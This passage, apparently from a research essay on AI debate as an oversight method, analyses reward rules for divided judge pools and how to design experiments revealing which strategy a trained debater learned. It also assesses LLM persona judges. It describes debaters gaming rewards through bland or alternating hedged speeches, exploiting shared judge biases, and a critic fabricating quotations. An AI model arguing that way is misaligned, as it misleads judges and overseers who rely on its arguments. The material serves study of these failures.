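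A debate would stop being zero-sum if each debater's reward were its win rate with the type of judge it does worst with. When the ban's defender makes the health appeal, its lowest win rate is 0.15, with liberty-first judges, and its opponent's is 0.10, with health-first judges, so the two rewards add up to 0.25. When the defender uses the general argument, they add up to 1. Under this reward, both debaters would gain from speeches that don't split the judges. That might make debates less divisive, but it would give the debaters a shared interest, and debate relies on each having every reason to expose flaws in the other's arguments.

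Organisers could keep the contest zero-sum by giving the opponent whatever reward the defender doesn't get. Only the defender would then have to persuade every type of judge, much as under a unanimity rule.

#### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The system, called Community Notes, predicts each rating as

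μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term is high when the note's slant fits the rater's outlook. The system estimates all of these from the ratings and shows a note only if iₙ is high enough, so a note can't qualify just because one large group likes its slant.

A simplified form of this rule, applied to the car-ban speeches, places health-first judges at f = 1 and liberty-first judges at f = −1. The health appeal's win rate is then 0.525 + 0.375f, so its general helpfulness is 0.525, compared with 0.62 for the general argument and 0.65 for the side-by-side speech. This rule therefore ranks the side-by-side speech first, whereas the worst-type rule ranks the general argument first. How the organisers choose to reward agreement can determine whether debaters learn to hedge.

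#### The Habermas Machine

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write statements that a small, divided group could endorse. The model drafted candidate statements from the members' written opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the one with the best combined score. People preferred its statements to the best opinion written by a member of the group more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

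Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Group members write opinions, the system predicts how each of them would rank several draft statements, and a voting procedure picks the winner. Members then criticise the winner and the system revises it. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The most successful statements included dissenting views while following the majority's position, which makes them closer to the side-by-side speech than to what the worst-type rule favours.

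#### Sound or bland?

Outside judges rated the Habermas Machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the mediators', so the statements apparently had substance. But the system doesn't check facts, so a false belief shared by the whole group could end up in the statement.

Community Notes offers better evidence about accuracy. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that the system had shown to users and found 97.5% of them entirely accurate. This suggests that agreement across camps can select for sound claims when the question is factual and people can look up the sources. However, the system achieves this accuracy partly by withholding most proposed notes, which never gain enough agreement to appear.

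Suppose an empty speech leaves every judge undecided and, because judges have to pick a winner, wins half the time. If the reward is the average win rate over a 60/40 pool, the health appeal beats the empty speech by 0.60 to 0.50. If the reward is the lowest win rate among the judge types, the empty speech wins by 0.50 to 0.15. A debater trained on the lowest win rate will use a good general argument if it finds one, but it will learn to give bland speeches on questions where every substantive argument puts off some type of judge.

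A debater can also do well with the worst type by alternating between speeches. Suppose a mirror image of the side-by-side speech leads with liberty and wins 58% of health-first judges and 72% of liberty-first ones. A debater that gives each version half the time wins 65% of both types, which is more than the general argument wins. Alternating works if the organisers measure the worst type by averaging over many debates, but not if they score every speech separately.

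None of these rules corrects for shared bias, because a trick that works equally well on every judge also raises the general-helpfulness term.

### When the debater doesn't know the mix

So far the debater has known what share of the judges hold each priority, or has learned it from verdicts. Those shares may be wrong if the organisers change the pool after training or the debater meets a different public. If the debater knows only that between 50% and 70% of the judges put health first, the health appeal could win as few as 53% of debates. The general argument wins 62% whatever the mix, and the side-by-side speech wins at least 65%.

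A debater that prepares for the least favourable mix of judges follows a maxmin rule, which means it maximises the minimum it can get. Sapiro-Gheiler (2023), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, applies this rule to a politician deciding how to disclose information about a welfare programme. All voters start with the same belief about the programme, but some need to expect higher benefits per dollar than others before they approve of it. The politician knows only the voters' average strictness and the lowest and highest strictness possible.

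In the simplest case, the programme either works or doesn't. Suppose the chance that it works is 1/3, and the average voter approves if she thinks the chance is above 40%. If every voter had exactly that standard, the politician could win approval about 83% of the time by bringing their belief to just over 40% in five cases out of six and admitting failure in the sixth.

That plan fails if nearly all voters are slightly stricter than 40% and a few are very lenient, because the average stays the same but almost everyone rejects the programme. Sapiro-Gheiler treats the problem as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the worst possible mix of voters after seeing the politician's plan. Under the best plan, the politician still admits failure outright in one case out of six. In the other five, voters' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 80%, so Nature has no single level to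 set the voters' standards just above. This plan guarantees approval only 5/12 of the time, about 42%, so not knowing the mix halves the guaranteed chance of approval.

The model fits judges who want the same thing but differ in how much evidence they require, so it fits the car-ban pool less well, where health-first and liberty-first judges want different things. Like the three-voter election, it also assumes advance commitment and leaves out the opponent.

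Ordinary debate training wouldn't teach this kind of caution. With one judge per debate, the expected win rate is linear in the judges' shares of the pool. So if organisers vary the health-first share at random between 50% and 70%, a debater that isn't told the current mix gets the same average reward as with a steady 60%. To make it prepare for the worst mix, organisers would have to keep shifting the pool towards whichever judges the debater currently persuades least, as worst-group training does.

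## How can one tell which strategy a debater has learned?

A debater's overall win rate is a poor guide to how it wins. In the 60/40 pool, the health appeal wins 60% of debates, the general argument 62% and the side-by-side speech 66%, so three debaters with very different strategies would have almost the same win rate. To tell them apart, researchers have to control which judges each debater trains on and then test it on one judge type at a time.

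### Training the copies

The experiment trains several copies of one model. One copy trains with a fixed judge that puts health first. Others train with pools in which 50%, 60% or 80% of the judges put health first and the rest put liberty first, or with pools that reverse these proportions. All copies debate the same questions, and none is told which type of judge it faces.

Without the mirror-image pools, one could mistake a habit from before training for an appeal to the majority. If the starting model already tends to talk about health, it may keep doing so whichever pool it is trained against.

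Before training, the organisers should show both types of judge ready-made health and liberty speeches. If the same speech works best on both types, no mix of judges will give debaters a reason to choose between strategies.

If the car-ban figures were right and debaters could use only the health appeal, the liberty appeal and the general argument, debaters trained on the even pool would learn to make the general argument, and those trained on the 80/20 pool would learn to make the health appeal. The 60/40 pool is harder to predict, because the health appeal needs a majority of about 63% against an opponent that never changes but only 54% against one that learns. The argument a debater learned from that pool would therefore show how much the opponent's learning matters.

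Luck in the early verdicts could also determine what a copy learns, so each pool needs several training runs. With three runs on each of two pools, chance alone would make every run on either pool rely more on health than every run on the other 10% of the time. With four runs per pool, this would happen about 3% of the time. Thousands of extra verdicts on a single pair of copies can show that those two copies differ, but not that the pools caused the difference.

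The copies also need common opponents, because in self-play they all win half their debates. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each checkpoint of their mathematics debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver's win rate against a given critic rose for roughly the first 40% of training and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling. The same test on the car-ban copies would show whether a checkpoint that talks only about asthma is where training settles or one stage in a cycle.

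### What each strategy looks like

After training, every copy debates before health-first judges, liberty-first judges and several types of judge that were not in the training pool, such as those who care most about cost or about keeping the city as it is. The table uses the assumed win rates from the 60/40 pool.

| Strategy | Health-first judges | Liberty-first judges | After training on the reversed pool | When the opponent can demand clarification | Held-out types |
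|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | 90% | 15% | The two figures swap | Little change | Wins only if they share the majority's values |
| Hedged argument | 72% | 58% | Still moderate with both | Falls, especially if the wording was ambiguous | May fail |
| General argument | 62% | 62% | No change | Little change | Still about 62% |

The hedged argument is the hardest to identify. A debater that alternates between a speech leading with health and one leading with liberty persuades 65% of each type of judge, a result that a good general argument could also produce. Asking for clarification does little to expose the hedge, because both appeals are already made openly.

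Researchers can test this by removing the passage on asthma from the speech and asking fresh judges of each type to decide again. If the debater was making two appeals side by side, it should lose votes mainly among health-first judges, and it may even gain some from liberty-first judges. If the passage was part of a general argument, the debater should lose votes about equally among both types.

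### How many verdicts it takes

Suppose researchers want to know whether two copies have different win rates, p₁ and p₂. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent judgments needed for each copy is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison | Win rates | Judgments per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Health appeal and general argument, whole 60/40 pool | 0.60 and 0.62 | 9,300 |
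| The same speeches, health-first judges only | 0.90 and 0.62 | 33 |
| The same speeches, liberty-first judges only | 0.15 and 0.62 | 13 |
| Side-by-side speech and general argument, health-first judges only | 0.72 and 0.62 | 340 |

With the 4,800 debates mentioned earlier, the difference between win rates of 0.60 and 0.62 would be two standard errors, so the chance of detecting it would be only about even. The difference is hard to detect because, averaged over the pool, the health appeal's large gain with one type of judge nearly cancels its large loss with the other. Even 9,300 judgments per copy would show only that one copy wins slightly more often. Testing each type of judge separately takes a few dozen judgments and shows which type the debater is persuading.

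These figures assume that every judgment comes from a different debate. If several judges read the same transcript, an unusually good speech will sway many of them at once. With N judgments in total, m judges per transcript and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on the same transcript, the sample is worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. If ten judges read each of 930 transcripts and ρ is 0.2, the 9,300 verdicts are worth about 3,300. Adding judges can't make up for a lack of debates. At that correlation, 100 transcripts are never worth more than 500 independent judgments, however many people read them.

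*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports a sample of only 20 debates against strategies written by people. A Gemini judge gave the system the win in 17 of them (85%), which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Claude and GPT-4.1 also judged the same 20 transcripts, which brought the total to 60 verdicts but added no new debates.

Reusing transcripts is still a good way to compare judges, since differences in their verdicts can't come from the speeches. The analysis has to group verdicts on the same transcript, as Carro and colleagues did when several of their AI panels read the same debate.

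### Evidence or shared bias

A copy of the debater that wins 62% of its debates with every type of judge, including the held-out types, has learned a way of arguing that works across judges. It may still be winning with padding, because padding that worked on every type would produce the same win rates.

The copies therefore also need to debate questions with known answers, which the organisers keep out of training. Each copy should argue the true side in half of these debates and the false side in the other half, against the same opponents. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* applied the same idea to its rhetorical tricks.

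Suppose two copies of a debater each win 62% of these debates. The first wins 80% when arguing for the correct answer and 44% when arguing for an incorrect one, so its arguments depend heavily on evidence. The second wins 63% and 61%, so what persuades its judges has almost nothing to do with whether its answer is correct. About 25 judgments for each side would usually be enough to detect the first copy's gap.

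Measuring the judge's accuracy separately from the debater's win rate also helps. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* does this by having a debater argue against an identical copy of itself and counting how often the judge picks the right answer. Neither copy can win by being the better speaker, so the judge's accuracy measures how much their arguments help.

The factual questions should resemble the value questions as closely as possible, because a debater might argue honestly about algebra and still pad its speeches about traffic. Asking whether pollution fell in a city that tried a ban would be a better test, since the debater would use the same kind of material as in the main debate. But a debater that handles air-quality data honestly could still exploit a bias the judges share when arguing about how much clean air is worth.

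One can catch some dishonesty without knowing the correct answer. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was attacking. Software could detect this in a debate about a car ban, or any other question, by comparing every quotation with the transcript and the source documents.

### Can persona judges stand in for people?

Training several copies on seven or more pools would take far more verdicts than people could supply, so most would have to come from persona judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of debate before people and before personas modelled on them, so their results can show how closely the personas match the people.

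The team surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims such as whether cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Each format produced 448 usable sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the sessions.

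| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise its 15.2-point lead over consultancy among mainstream judges, but the lead was larger in that group because consultancy made those judges worse. The lead among sceptics could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the groups (p = 0.13).

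Some of debate's lead over consultancy may come from having better or more practised judges. The debate judges were 51 of the original 68, and the team picked them partly for their thoughtful engagement in the consultancy sessions.

The team then gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges and had it judge in their place. These persona judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters could see the persona and 77.3% when they couldn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

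Rahman and colleagues treat this as good news for AI supervision. It may be for someone who only wants correct verdicts, but it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants to know how people would vote. A perfect imitation of a person who gets 70% of claims right would also get 70% right and make the same mistakes. A judge that is right 78.5% of the time must disagree with people on at least 8.4% of claims because it is more accurate.

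The actual disagreement was much larger. After debates, persona judges reached the same verdict as the person they were imitating 66.1% of the time. Two judges with these levels of accuracy would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona was less accurate, so the same calculation gives only about 58%, but it agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%. In debates, the personas made the model more accurate without making its verdicts match people's more often. In consultancy, they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

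#### Judges that know too much

In earlier simulations of people, models were already too well informed. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) asked simulated participants for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With the more recent models it tested, most participants gave exactly the right figure, which the paper calls a hyper-accuracy distortion.

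Adding personal detail doesn't seem to fix this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) simulated particular people using extensive data about them, including their cognitive test results, and the simulations still tended to show perfect knowledge that the people lacked. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found that surveys and interviews reduced most kinds of distortion by about half, but did not reduce the simulations' tendency to choose more rationally than the participants had.

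In debate training, a judge like this would reject false claims that a person would believe. If a debater makes up a claim that 12% of vans will be exempt, a well-informed persona may notice the error when an ordinary resident may not. The debater would then look more honest in the experiment than it would be with the public.

#### Judges that are moved by the wrong things

Knowledge matters less on value questions, where the verdict depends on which arguments move the judge. The evidence on whether LLMs can simulate how people respond to arguments is mixed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. Given each person's starting opinion, five of the six models showed no overall lean. But all six changed their opinions more often than people did, and by less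 each time. None could rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Adding demographic and personality profiles made no consistent difference.

The failure to rank comments is the most serious of these for debate, because a persona pool could have the right share of judges on each side of the car ban and still reward the wrong speeches.

Other studies are more favourable. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agreed with human raters about debate speeches roughly as closely as those raters agreed with one another. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), an AI persuader got similar scores with people (7.85, 4.81 and 4.94 on three measures) and with simulations built from those people's profiles (7.50, 4.47 and 4.77). However, a model did the scoring, and similar averages don't show that each simulation responded like the person it was based on.

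A model can also match people on average because it follows the majority. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while a model agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time. Such a model would be useful for predicting the most common verdict, but a judge pool needs liberty-first personas that vote like the minority. If the model drifts towards the majority, a 60/40 pool could become nearly equivalent to a single judge.

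Demographic profiles alone may not prevent this. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports* reports that a simulation given only a person's demographics agreed more with one given no information about the person than with the person. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), which used two fairly small models and American data from the World Values Survey, demographic personas changed most answers little and a few answers a lot, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

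Telling a model what to believe can drive the types too far apart, as it did with Carro and colleagues' AI judges. Simulations can also exaggerate the effects of experiments. Across five experiments in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports*, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the real one, and richer self-reports only reduced this to 4.9 times.

An error of that size would increase the number of judgments needed. If real people responded to the car-ban speeches a fifth as strongly as the personas did, measured on the logistic scale, the health appeal would win 61% of health-first people instead of 90%, and the general argument would win 52% instead of 62%. Telling the two strategies apart within that group would then take about 540 judgments per copy instead of 33.

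Researchers could feasibly train the copies on personas and test the finished ones on people, since Rahman and colleagues collected 896 sessions of about 11 minutes each. They could also check the personas beforehand by giving them arguments that people have already judged, as *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans* (2026) does. If the personas rank those arguments differently than people did, fine-tuning a separate judge model on each group's verdicts would be better than writing longer descriptions of its members.

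### Leaks, missing types and biased coders

If the debater can work out the judge's type, the experiment no longer tests an unknown judge. The debater could infer the type from a prompt that both models share, or from the question itself if the organisers happened to assign more liberty-first judges to certain questions. Judges who ask questions, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' debates, can also reveal their type. The simplest safeguard is to finish the debate first and draw the judge afterwards, with the same odds for every question. The judge then can't take part in the debate, so this design can't show how a debater would adapt during a conversation.

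With only two types in the pool, an argument can seem general because it relies on something those two types happen to share, such as a dislike of the council. Testing on held-out types helps only if there are enough of them. If researchers pick three held-out types at random and the argument works on all three, it could still fail on as many as 63% of the types they could have picked, at the 95% confidence level. If they pick ten and it works on all ten, that upper limit falls to 26%.

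The held-out judge types also need to include different models and, ideally, people, because a new persona on the same model may keep that model's biases.

Researchers will also want to count the appeals in the speeches, and with thousands of debates they will probably use a model. If that model shares the judges' biases, it may also mistake confident jargon for evidence. Rahman and colleagues used two models to code their debaters' tactics and counted a tactic only when both detected it. But one of the two was GPT-4o, which had also written the arguments and played the persona judges.

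Their most common category was "conflicting evidence", which both coders found in about two thirds of debates. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer used it nearly as often as those arguing for the right one (43% to 48% of the time, against 52% to 56%). The team had supplied misinformation sources for the false side to cite, so the label shows that a speaker presented evidence, but not whether the evidence was good. Human coders who don't know which pool a copy came from, or who won, would avoid some of the shared bias, but they would still need to check the sources to find out whether the debater was telling the truth.
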